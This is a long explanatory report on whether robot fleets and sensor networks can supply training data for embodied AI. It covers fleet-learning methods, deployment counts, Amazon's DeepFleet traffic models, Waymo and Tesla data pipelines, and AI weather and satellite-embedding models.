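# Robot fleets and sensor networks as a route to embodied AI: deployments, learning and safety

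## Robot fleets, sensor networks and embodied AI: the basic ideas

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine, such as a robot arm, a driverless car or a drone. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), an account of a panel at a congress of automotive engineers, defines it for laypeople as AI "that can do something physical". Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where two older technologies overlap: classical industrial robots, which have little autonomy, and software agents, which have some autonomy but no body. They acknowledge that the term is partly marketing, used to distinguish recent work from decades of ordinary robotics.

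A robot fleet is a large number of robots or driverless vehicles that one operator runs through common software. A sensor network is a large number of instruments, such as weather stations, satellites and roadside cameras, that measure the world and send their data to a common store but take no actions themselves. A robot's log pairs what the robot sensed with what it did next, while a weather station's log contains only measurements.

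A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what its sensors detect into its next action. Engineers write it as π_θ(A | o, g), the probability of a short run of movements A, given the current observation o and the task instruction g. The θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, which change during training. A shared policy is one policy copied to every robot in a fleet. The robots don't have to communicate with each other to behave alike, because their models all use the same numbers.

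### Four arrangements that look alike

A hall of identical robot arms looks much the same under any of four arrangements until one arm drops a box.

When many machines run a fixed program, the drop changes nothing until an engineer rewrites it. Much factory automation works this way, and works well because the surroundings are designed to suit the machines. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a welding robot: sensors may adjust its exact motor commands, but engineers have designed the factory around it and prepared a response to each variation they expect.

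Central traffic control uses one program to coordinate many machines, assigning their jobs and routes and keeping them out of each other's way. If a box lies in an aisle, the program can send the other machines around it within seconds. This doesn't make any machine better at holding a box, although it looks much like collective learning.

A learned policy frozen at release was trained on data, perhaps a great many recorded grasps, but it does not change when the robot later drops a box. The company may store video of the drop for its insurers or repair staff without using it to train the policy. Claims about fleets often fail to distinguish storing data from training on it.

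The drop can change how the other arms grip only if the operator retrains the policy on the fleet's own experience. Fleet learning means pooling the experience of many machines to update the policy they all run. Even then, an individual arm usually does not learn as it works, but runs a fixed version of the policy until the next one arrives. In practice, this differs from a frozen policy in that new versions arrive and the fleet's own records are used to train them.

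Real installations mix these approaches. A single warehouse robot can take its route from a central program, drive its wheels with fixed code and grasp objects with a learned policy.

### From a dropped box to new software

Suppose a robot arm moves boxes from a belt to a shelf. It grips one box too near the corner, and the box falls when the arm lifts it.

While the robot works, its computer stores camera images, joint positions and the arm's movements. The record of one attempt, from start to success or failure, is called an episode. It is a list of pairs, (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and so on, each containing an observation and the action that went with it. At thirty readings a second, a rate common in current research, a forty-second attempt produces 1,200 pairs.

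The record has to reach a central store, and somebody has to label it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which an operator labels each episode a success or a failure before the complete record leaves the robot's site. Packing a phone into its retail box takes the robot two to three minutes and produces 1.58 gigabytes of data, so the system sends episodes separately from the live images that need an immediate reply. Other designs can upload first and label later. Either way, the label marks the attempt as failed without locating the mistake, which in this case happened at the grip, before the fall.

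What training can extract from the failure depends on the method.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what an expert did. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) classes as supervised learning from pairs of situations and expert actions. The training program adjusts θ to bring the policy's output closer to the expert's action, so nobody has to define a score. Experts usually supply examples by teleoperation, or driving the robot remotely. The dropped box is useless as an example for pure imitation, because the other arms should not copy it. It would have been useful if a supervisor had taken over before the box fell and regripped it, because the correction would pair the right movement with the situation in which the policy went wrong.

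Reinforcement learning trains from outcomes instead. A reward scores what happened, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Gammelli and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

V^π = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

the average, over attempts under policy π, of the rewards rₜ at each step t, with a factor γ that can make later rewards count for less. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, set the reward to 1 when an episode ends in success and to 0 otherwise, so the dropped box earns nothing. A second model, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a given movement in a given situation. As failed episodes accumulate, its estimate for corner grips falls, and training shifts the policy towards movements with better estimates. Here the failure itself carries information, with or without a correction.

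Fleets make this harder because the policy that produced an episode may be out of date by the time the episode reaches the training servers, and a person may have made some of the movements. Learning from such data requires off-policy methods, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as more complex and less stable than methods that learn only from the current policy's own attempts.

A hybrid approach uses failures to choose which successful movements to imitate. The software in *Learning from Fleet Experience* cuts a clip of up to three seconds from a failed episode, stopping about a third of a second before the end to leave out footage from after the failure. It then searches the fleet's successful episodes, which may well come from other arms, for stretches with the most similar camera views and joint positions, and typically keeps the ten closest. Training imitates the actions in those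 stretches and draws on them more often than on the rest.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its policy on two robots that had contributed no training data. This was a sensible precaution because two arms of the same model differ slightly in hardware and calibration, and a policy can become too specialised to the arms it learned from. During training, however, the researchers sent updates to the collecting robots without waiting for each new version to pass such a trial. This was reasonable because staff were standing by, but an operator whose robots work among the public has much stronger reason to test each update before releasing it.

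Finally, the operator sends the new policy back to every arm, typically as an over-the-air update, which is new software that machines in service receive through a network. If the policy runs on remote servers and the robots only send images and receive movement commands, as in that experiment, the operator can replace it on the servers. Even an arm that has never dropped a box now has a changed grip. A flaw in the new version also reaches every arm, which can lead to common-cause failure, where many machines fail together because they share the same fault.

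At least in these experiments, the loop still needs people to label attempts and reset the scene, for example by picking up a dropped box. A single drop will also rarely have a noticeable effect. *Learning from Fleet Experience* states its objective as J(θ) = E[y(τ)], the average success rate, where τ is an episode and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A rare failure barely changes that average, and a box dropped on the floor and a box dropped on somebody's foot both count as 0. Anyone who wants the injury to count more has to build that in separately.

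### The models, and the situations they have not met

The policies in both of these fleet experiments are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many build on a model already trained on images and text, so they don't have to learn everything from robot data. Some VLAs work as Perlo and colleagues describe, predicting the next token in a sequence much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. π₀, the VLA in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, instead starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a short run of continuous arm movements.

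Every policy depends on the situations in its training data. Distribution shift is the mismatch that arises when a robot encounters situations missing from that data, such as a wet carton or a shelf at a new height. Wang and colleagues treat this as normal for working robots, since homes and shops keep producing objects and requests that no fixed dataset covers. A policy can also cause the shift itself. If an arm trained by imitation drifts a centimetre off the path its demonstrators took, its cameras show a view missing from the demonstrations, so its next movement is slightly worse and the errors compound. Wang and colleagues found that this hurts imitation most on long tasks. Perlo and colleagues regard distribution shift as a source of accidental injury, particularly when a model trained in simulation operates in the real world.

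Distribution shift is both a hazard and the best argument for fleet learning, because many machines in many places will encounter and log more unusual cases than one machine in a laboratory.

A world model, unlike a policy, predicts what the sensors will register next, often given an action under consideration. *Embodied AI in Action* uses the example of a car forecasting a cyclist's path. A planning program can use such forecasts to compare several actions before the machine takes any. World models can also be trained on data from instruments that never act. A camera above a junction cannot supply examples of how to steer, but its footage can help train a model of how traffic moves. This is the main way a sensor network could contribute to embodied AI, but it is indirect, because something else still has to connect the predictions to movements.

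### The claim about fleets

One reason for the interest in large robot fleets and sensing systems is the claim that they will supply the physical experience AI lacks. Language models learned from text that people had written and put online. No comparable store of robot movements exists, and Perlo and colleagues call collecting such data a traditional bottleneck for the field. If robots produce this data as a by-product of their work, the shortage could ease as the number of robots grows. Wang and colleagues describe a flywheel in which deploying more robots improves the policy they share, and the better policy then helps later deployments.

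Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which builds models for robots, made a similar case in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). He tends to think about when the flywheel will start rather than when the technology will be finished. Levine has a commercial interest in this argument, as do most of Wang's co-authors, who work at the robot maker AGIBOT. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the broadest version of the argument, for AI in general, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that the next generation of agents will learn mostly from experience and will surpass human abilities as a result.

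Patel pointed out that companies had already deployed language models very widely, and no obvious flywheel had followed. Levine replied that one arguably exists, with people studying what the models do and adjusting them, and that physical work has some advantages. A badly folded shirt is easy to spot, and the robot can try again, whereas the reader of a wrong answer may never notice the error. He also granted that driving lacks this advantage, because a mistake on the road can be too serious to serve as practice. This is a significant concession for a theory about fleets, because driverless cars are among the most familiar autonomous machines.

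The claim holds only if the machines' records contain something that other data lack, operators train on those records rather than just store them, and the resulting improvement carries over to places and objects the fleet has not yet encountered. Simulation, video of people at work, and hand-held devices that record a person's grasp without a robot might supply the missing experience sooner or more cheaply than fleets would.

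The evidence on these points is of several kinds, which support different conclusions. Company records can show what is in service and what an operator says it does with the data, but they seldom show that the data improved anything. Controlled experiments can show that pooled experience caused an improvement, but only on the tasks and robots tested. Published models, including those trained on sensor-network data, show what a given body of data was enough to achieve. Crash statistics yield a rate only when someone has also counted exposure, the miles or hours in which harm could have occurred. Incident files, security tests and laboratory tests show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Laws and court rulings determine who is legally responsible for harm. Forecasts are arguments whose reliability depends on their assumptions.

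## Company records: the fleets in service and how their data are used

Published robot counts mix robots in service with robots that have only been built, sold, ordered or planned. A robot produces records only while it is running, so for fleet learning, whether the robots are in service matters as much as how many there are.

### Factories and warehouses

The largest count is of factory robots. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that 5 million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year, 59% of them in China. The 5 million robots have many owners and no common software, so they are not a single fleet. The release gives no figure for how many run a learned policy, and its total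 includes robots that add nothing to training data, such as welding robots on a fixed program.

Amazon has the largest fleet under one operator. It announced its millionth robot on June 30, 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025). Amazon said the robot had gone to a warehouse in Japan and that its network covered more than 300 sites. Fifteen months later, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still put the total at "more than a million", although Amazon was building two more robot factories.

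It is not clear what the million includes. *DeepFleet* (2025), a technical paper Amazon Robotics released within weeks of the announcement, puts the number of robots in the company's warehouses at "hundreds of thousands". The larger figure may include every robot Amazon has ever deployed, or the smaller one may leave out some types. Neither document explains the difference.

The total is also a poor guide to how many of the robots do anything new. Amazon's fleet began with wheeled machines that carry shelves to workers. Davey's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push* reports that Proteus, the company's first robot able to move freely near people, was working at 25 American sites in June 2026, and only in dock areas. Vulcan, an arm with force sensors that give it a sense of touch, works at sites in Spokane and Hamburg, and Infobae reports that Amazon won't extend its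 use until 2027. Amazon expects its number of robot arms to more than double in 2026, but the report gives no starting number.

### Driverless taxis and other fleets

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It plans to fund the expansion partly with $5 billion of new debt. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays the same report, attributes the plans to people familiar with them, and adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. To meet that target, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

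Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but an earlier estimate supports the figure of 4,000. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's count by city from the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, down to a few dozen in Denver. The ten largest city fleets add up to at least 3,600.

For most other kinds of machine, the figures come from the companies themselves and are older. Baidu reported more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in May 2025, most of them in China. Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin that June with roughly a dozen cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat, and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September. In October 2025, Starship Technologies had about 2,700 small wheeled robots that deliver meals and groceries. DJI said about 400,000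 of its farm drones were in use at the end of 2024. iRobot has sold more than 50 million household robots, but that total includes robots that have since been discarded. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, but these are usually destroyed on their first successful flight, so the number in service at any one time would be much smaller.

### Humanoids

The gap between robots announced and robots at work is widest for humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics counted humanoids for the first time in 2026 and found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The count excludes consumer and military models. To be counted, a robot must look human-like and operate autonomously in surroundings designed for people, but it doesn't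 need legs.

Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the 7,000 robots sold were not doing productive work. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted them to generate data for AI models. Carmakers, among the earliest industrial customers, were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants. A robot bought to generate data may still be useful for embodied AI, but the flywheel argument depends on data that are a free by-product of paid work.

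Shipments seem to be rising quickly. AGIBOT, the Chinese maker whose staff co-wrote one of the fleet-learning studies described earlier, said it had produced 15,000 humanoids by June 2026, 10,000 of them in the previous six months, and expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 that year (China Daily, *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). If the definitions match, AGIBOT built more humanoids in those six months than the federation counted as sold worldwide in all of 2025.

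AGIBOT presented those figures alongside a factory installation of eight robots. The robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts on a tablet production line for six days in June, in what the article calls "prototype validation". The company's supply-chain chief said the main obstacle to large-scale commercial use was the difficulty of finding commercially viable work for the robots, rather than manufacturing capacity.

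Announced deployments are even further from a working fleet. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* describes an agreement between Humanoid, a British robot maker, and the German parts supplier Schaeffler to deploy an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032. The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites. Robots will handle boxes at one and test near-full-scale operations at the other.

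The two companies also signed a supply agreement for at least a million actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. At thirty joints per robot, that would be enough for more than 30,000 robots, far more than the Schaeffler plan needs. Humanoid evidently hopes for many other customers, but the agreement doesn't show that it has them.

The second plan is more openly conditional. GXO, a warehouse operator, and Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid, intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Trials in live warehouses begin in 2027, and the rollout depends on the robots meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety. If both plans succeeded in full, they would put 3,000 humanoids to work, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the number of industrial robots that factories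 installed in 2025.

| Machines | Number | Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots, all owners | 5 million | 2025 | In operation | International Federation of Robotics |
| Amazon warehouse robots | More than 1 million | October 2026 | In operation, on the company's count | Infobae |
| Service robots for transport, hospitality and cleaning | About 199,000 | 2024 | Sold that year | Reuters |
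| Waymo taxis | 4,000 | October 2026 | In the fleet | DiMauro |
| Waymo taxis | 20,000 | End of 2027 | Planned | DiMauro |
| Humanoids, all makers | About 7,000 | 2025 | Sold that year | Reuters |
| Humanoids, all makers | 90,000 | 2026 | Bank forecast of shipments | Reuters |
| AGIBOT humanoids | 15,000 | June 2026 | Produced to date | China Daily |
| Humanoid's robots at Schaeffler | 1,000 to 2,000 | By 2032 | Planned | Reuters |
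| Apptronik's robots at GXO | Up to 1,000 | Over four years | Planned, subject to trials | Robotics & Automation News |

### DeepFleet: learning to predict warehouse traffic

Amazon has published an unusually detailed account of how it uses its fleet's records.

DeepFleet is a set of models that predict how the robots on a warehouse floor will move. It falls under central traffic control. Amazon's new step is to train the models on the fleet's past movements, which makes them narrow world models that cover only the robots on the floor.

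The paper represents a floor as a network of M marked points joined by permitted moves. At time t, the record for robot i is

sᵢ(t) = (p, θ, g, ℓ),

its position, heading, goal and load status. The robot can do only a few things next: move forward some number of points, turn, load, unload or wait. The prediction task is to take the last K steps of states S and actions A and produce the next H steps:

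(Â, Ŝ) over the next H steps = F(A, S over the last K steps).

Recording is part of normal operation, because a central coordinator assigns the robots' jobs and must track their positions anyway. No one needs to label the data, since what each robot did next serves as the correct answer for the model's prediction. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes this arrangement as self-supervised.

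Although Amazon knows what algorithms its robots run, Durham, in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, gives two reasons for training a model to predict their behavior instead of simulating them. The first is that the robots' interactions are hard to simulate accurately. The second is that learning to predict prepares the model for other tasks, so engineers could later adapt it to forecast congestion, choose routes or reschedule jobs.

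Amazon Robotics built four versions, which differ mainly in how much of the floor each takes into account.

The robot-centric model works from one robot's surroundings. Its input covers the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor markers and the 100 nearest objects, together with the robot's last five states and actions. From these it gives a probability for each possible next action. Training minimises

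L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p(aᵢ(t) | recent observations and actions),

which penalises the model whenever it gave a low probability to what the robot really did. This is behaviour cloning, with the existing warehouse software in the role of the expert.

To forecast a whole floor, the program applies the same model to every robot and passes the chosen actions to a fixed set of traffic rules. Each robot tries to reserve the points it needs and waits if another robot already holds one of them. The resulting positions become the input for the next prediction.

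The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's actions, but it uses data from the entire floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel, and predicts the next picture much as a video model would. The graph-floor model keeps the network of points and passes information between neighbouring points, so a blockage in one aisle can affect its predictions for the next aisle.

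The researchers tested all four on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training. Each model forecast 60 seconds ahead, and the researchers compared the predicted paths with the real ones, after aligning the two in time so that a right path at a slightly wrong speed would not count as wholly wrong. They also measured how well each model reproduced congestion, defined as

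c = (t_total − t_free) / t_total.

Here t_total is the robots' actual travel time, and t_free is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another.

| Model in *DeepFleet* | Adjustable numbers | Training data, robot-hours | Average position error, metres | Error in predicted congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.68 | 3.4% |
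| Robot-floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.11 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.02 | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.75 | 14.2% |

The congestion errors are relative. If robots actually spend 20% of their time held up by others, an error of 3.4% means a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%. An overestimate as large as the image-floor model's would mean a forecast of 57%. In that model's forecasts, robots also jumped across the floor from one second to the next.

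The comparison does not clearly show that local information is more useful than a view of the whole floor, though the researchers lean toward that conclusion. They sized each model to the hardware they had, and the robot-centric model trained on about seven times as many robot-hours as the robot-floor model. The robot-floor model still did best at predicting when robots would load and unload. A firmer result is that the graph-floor model, though very small, came fairly close to the best model at predicting position, apparently because its structure already contains the layout of the aisles.

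Amazon Robotics then varied the size of the two most promising designs and the amount of training. Larger models reached lower training error on the same amount of data, which suggests that more could still be learned from the fleet's records. Extrapolating from much smaller models, the researchers estimated that a graph-floor model with about a billion parameters should train on 6.6 million recorded floor episodes. This estimate is based on how accurately the models predict movements, not on whether they help move packages faster.

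The models learn to predict what Amazon's robots will do next, so even a perfect one would reproduce today's traffic jams. To improve the traffic, a planning program has to use the forecasts, for example by choosing the route with the least predicted delay. The paper does not test such a program, and it describes these applications as still in development. It does not explain how Amazon checks a new version before using it on a live floor, or which of the four designs, if any, is in service.

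### The 10% claim

In its announcement, Amazon made the stronger claim that DeepFleet would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) called the figure an estimate. Durham wrote that DeepFleet could already help assign jobs and steer robots around congestion, "increasing the efficiency of our robot deployments by 10%", which is a different measure from travel time. By October 2026, Infobae was reporting the 10% reduction as already achieved, on Amazon's word.

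None of these accounts gives a baseline, a measurement period or a comparison group of warehouses that ran without DeepFleet, and the technical paper reports no travel times. An outsider therefore can't separate the model's effect from that of a quieter season, newer robots or a change in how Amazon stores its stock. The ideal test would be to run DeepFleet on randomly chosen floors or in randomly chosen weeks, and compare travel time per job with and without it at similar order volumes. Amazon may well have done this internally, since it controls the floors and collects the data.

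The paper's definition of congestion allows a partial check of the 10% figure. If robots lose a fraction c of their travel time to delays caused by other robots, perfect traffic control on the same trips could save at most c. A fleet that loses 8% to congestion therefore cannot cut travel time by 10% just by avoiding it. The rest would have to come from shorter trips, which better job assignment could provide. *DeepFleet* reports how accurately each model predicts c but not c itself, so the company's 10% figure is plausible but outsiders cannot test it.

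### Waymo: from driving logs to simulated tests

A warehouse robot that waits too long loses a few seconds, but a driverless taxi can't learn by making its worst mistakes on the road, as Levine conceded. Waymo therefore does much of its practice in simulation, using data its cars have recorded.

In a December 2025 company article, Waymo described a loop made up of a driver, a simulator and a critic. The driver is the policy that all the cars share. The critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving, such as hesitating halfway through a turn, even if it didn't lead to a crash. Waymo then generates better versions of the manoeuvre and adds them to the training data. The retrained driver must pass simulated tests and a safety review before the company sends it to the cars.

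The simulation is harder than replaying a log. Suppose a van was following a Waymo car during the recorded drive, and the new software brakes a second earlier than the old software did. In a replay, the van carries on at its original speed and runs into the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. To avoid such false crashes, the simulator needs models of other road users that react to the car. The test then depends on how accurate those models are. If the simulated van always brakes in time, the simulator will miss the cases in which a real van would not.

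People still do some of the work alongside automatic flagging. Human annotators marked the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving records that the company first released to researchers in 2019. Waymo's account of its training loop does not give the share of driving data the company keeps, the pass mark for a simulated test or the number of cars that receive a new version first.

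Fleet size matters because a larger fleet encounters rare events more often. If each car drives 150 miles a day, 4,000 cars cover 600,000 miles, and an event that happens once in ten million miles will occur about every seventeen days. With 20,000 cars, it would occur every three or four days. But most of the additional miles would repeat situations Waymo has already recorded thousands of times, so the value of a larger fleet depends heavily on how well the critic picks out the exceptions.

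### Tesla: choosing clips from customers' cars

Tesla has the same selection problem on a much larger scale. Its customers own millions of cars with cameras and an onboard computer, and the company could not upload everything those cameras capture. Andrej Karpathy, who then ran Tesla's AI team, explained its solution at a computer vision conference in June 2021.

Engineers wrote 221 triggers, small programs that detect situations likely to expose an error. One checked for disagreement between the camera system and the radar that Tesla's cars then carried. Another checked for objects that flickered in and out of detection between video frames. When a trigger fired, the car saved a short clip for upload.

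Tesla also ran new networks in what it calls shadow mode. The network processes camera images in a customer's car but doesn't control the steering or brakes, so the company can find its mistakes on real roads without them affecting how the car drives. Karpathy described seven rounds in which the team ran a network in shadow mode, collected clips of its errors, corrected the labels and trained it again. The result was a million ten-second videos containing about six billion labelled objects.

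Software did most of the labelling, and people checked and corrected its output. Unlike the network in the car, the software could take as long as it needed and use later frames to interpret earlier ones. If spray hid a lorry for two seconds, for example, the software could use the frames after it reappeared to work out where it had been.

Triggers capture only the kinds of events that engineers thought to look for. If the cameras, the radar and the driver all miss a hazard, there is no disagreement to set off a trigger, and the car may never save the clip. The clips also cannot be used alone to estimate how often anything happens, because Tesla chose them for being difficult. Estimating a rate would require a count of all the miles in which no trigger fired.

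Karpathy's figures describe a system for detecting objects. In 2024 Tesla moved to a network that turns camera images into driving commands, so its customers' steering and braking could also serve as examples to imitate. The company has typically released new versions to employees and a small group of customers before the rest. It has not published its current triggers or the standard a version must meet before wider release. Nor has it published a comparison between a network trained on triggered clips and one trained on the same number of randomly chosen clips, which would show how much selecting clips this way improves the network.

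## Sensor networks and the models trained on them

Unlike Tesla's cars, sensor networks record no actions, but they cover far more of the planet than any robot fleet does.

### The main networks

Satellites produce enormous amounts of data. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites NASA figures that put the agency's Earth science archive at 178.7 petabytes in the 2025 financial year, with about 160 terabytes arriving each day. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, in pixels as small as 10 metres across, and anyone may use the images. Planet, a company that sells daily images, has said it operates about 200 satellites.

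Instruments on the ground and at sea are much sparser. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) lists those used for Google's newest weather model: roughly 5,000 airport weather stations, about 15,000 stations in regional networks, and ships and buoys that sent some 3,000 observations an hour in 2024. Most of the regional stations are in Europe and North America. Below the ocean surface, the international Argo programme operates about 4,000 drifting floats. Each typically dives to 2,000 metres and comes up every ten days to transmit its readings.

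Cameras and phones are harder to compare because each company counts something different. Flock Safety, which sells roadside licence-plate cameras in the United States, has claimed more than 20 billion readings a month, counting the same car every time it passes. Google said in 2022 that its Street View cars and other cameras had collected more than 220 billion images. Google's Android earthquake system uses the motion sensors in people's phones. Its developers reported in 2025 that it had helped raise the number of people with access to earthquake warnings to 2.5 billion. Makers of home cameras rarely publish how many are in use.

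Driverless taxis are both robots and moving sensors. Each Waymo car has as many as 29 cameras, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), so a fleet of 4,000 could carry up to 116,000 cameras.

### AlphaEarth Foundations: 64 numbers for each place

Satellite images are plentiful, but labels for them are scarce because someone usually has to visit a site to confirm what is there, such as soybeans in a field. AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google and Google DeepMind, is designed to reduce the number of labels needed. It compresses a year of satellite records into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar places (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, *AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025).

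Sixty-four one-byte numbers represent each 10-metre square of land for each year. A year of data therefore takes up 640 kilobytes per square kilometre and less than 100 terabytes for all the world's land, which is less than NASA's archive gains in a day.

The training data contain more than 3 billion observations from nine gridded sources, including optical images, radar, laser measurements of forest height, elevation and climate records. A tenth source is text from Wikipedia articles and records of where species live. The training sites cover only about 1.1% of the Earth's land.

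During training, an encoder turns the images of a place into its embedding, u. Decoders then use u to reconstruct what each instrument measured there on a given date. They also receive the date and the instrument's viewing angle, so u doesn't have to store those details and can concentrate on the ground itself. In simplified form, the training program minimises

L = Σₛ ℓₛ(ŷₛ, yₛ) + a|u · u′| + b·D + c·T.

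The first term adds up the reconstruction errors for each source s. In the second, u′ is the embedding of another place, and the penalty spreads embeddings out so that the model can't describe every place the same way. D measures the disagreement between two copies of the model, one working from incomplete inputs, and T measures the mismatch with text about the same location. The factors a, b and c set how much each term counts.

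Brown and colleagues tested the embeddings on 15 mapping tasks, such as telling crops apart or detecting changes in land use. They gave a very simple classifier a few labelled places and their embeddings, then measured its errors at other places. With the largest label sets, usually a few hundred examples per category, errors were about 23.9% lower on average than with the best competing method for each task. The advantage fell to 10.4% with ten labels per category and 4.2% with one, so the embeddings do not remove the need for labels.

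The most striking result was for evapotranspiration, the water that land and plants lose to the air, where AlphaEarth's estimates explained 58% of the variation and no other method explained more than 20%. AlphaEarth lost one comparison, on detecting changes in land use without labelled examples, to a model pre-trained on ordinary photographs.

Google's researchers assembled this set of tests themselves, so outside results matter, and Stewart and colleagues review several. One study of American farmland found the embeddings competitive when researchers trained and tested a classifier in the same region, but less reliable when they applied it to another. In Togo, an older model called Presto mapped cropland better than the embeddings did. A robot policy also becomes less reliable outside the buildings where its training data was collected.

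More data also stopped helping on some tasks. Accuracy at mapping African cropland levelled off somewhere between 100 million and 1 billion training observations, but accuracy at identifying American trees was still rising at the full 3 billion.

Google revised the embeddings in November 2025 and has committed to adding a layer each year. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) reports that Tessera, the main open rival, processes each pixel separately and uses only two satellite sources. Its training is also simpler. According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training takes two random sets of cloud-free dates for one pixel and makes their embeddings more similar, while discouraging the 128 numbers in each embedding from duplicating one another. A third product, Embedded Seamless Data, has coarser 30-metre pixels and only 12 numbers for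 each, but goes back to 2000.

### Forecasting weather from instrument readings

A conventional weather forecast begins with data assimilation, which combines new readings with the previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere on a grid. This estimate is called an analysis. A physics program then starts from the analysis and calculates how the atmosphere will develop, and other software adjusts the results for particular places.

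The first successful AI weather models replaced only the physics program. They learned from archives of past analyses, mainly ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) notes that ERA5 draws on less than 5% of the available observations. Much of the rest is probably redundant, since neighbouring satellite pixels often carry nearly the same information, but training a model only on ERA5 can't show whether it is.

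*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) presents Aardvark Weather, a system that produces forecasts directly from sensor readings. An encoder estimates the current state of the atmosphere from stations, ships, balloons and satellites, a processor moves the estimate forward a day at a time, and a decoder produces local forecasts. Aardvark used about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. On data from 2018, its temperature forecasts near the ground were more accurate than those of the American physics model, GFS, at every range, but less accurate than those of ECMWF's physics model for most of the forecast period. Its errors for the pressure pattern about five kilometres up were larger than those of both GFS and ECMWF's model for the first eight days.

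Aardvark needs no physics model when it forecasts, but its training relied heavily on ERA5. Its published results also need some caution, because *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) could not reproduce the fully tuned version's station scores. Aardvark's developers had released that version's weights for only one forecast range.

ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP removes the analysis from training as well. It takes every reading from a 12-hour window and predicts the readings in the next 12 hours, in four three-hour steps. As Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, explain, the training program minimises a weighted squared error,

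L = Σᵢ wᵢ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is a future reading, ŷᵢ is the prediction and wᵢ is how much that reading counts. To predict what a satellite will measure tonight, the model has to form some internal representation of clouds and how they move. The satellite readings don't label clouds, although the training data also include weather stations' reports of cloud cover.

GraphDOP's near-surface temperature forecasts for June 2022 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics started with a typical error of 1.8 degrees Celsius, compared with 2.4 for ECMWF's physics model. The difference disappeared by day four. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics model was more accurate. Both sets of forecasts were on the same grid, which was coarser than the physics model's usual one, and GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter. For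 longer forecasts, GraphDOP uses its own predictions as input, so its errors accumulate much as they do for a robot arm that has drifted off its path.

By April 2026, a prototype was producing daily forecasts ten minutes after the last observations arrived. Its developers still had to work out how to handle the loss of an instrument, which is common in real networks. A newer ECMWF version takes in two days of observations, according to *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026).

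WeatherNext 3, Google's model, combines both approaches. It starts from two conventional analyses and adds the latest 12 hourly satellite images, which lets it issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six. It produces 64 possible forecasts each time, and training scores them with the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

X and X′ are two randomly drawn forecasts, and y is the actual outcome. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from y. The second rewards spread among the forecasts, so the model gains nothing from forecasts that agree closely but are wrong.

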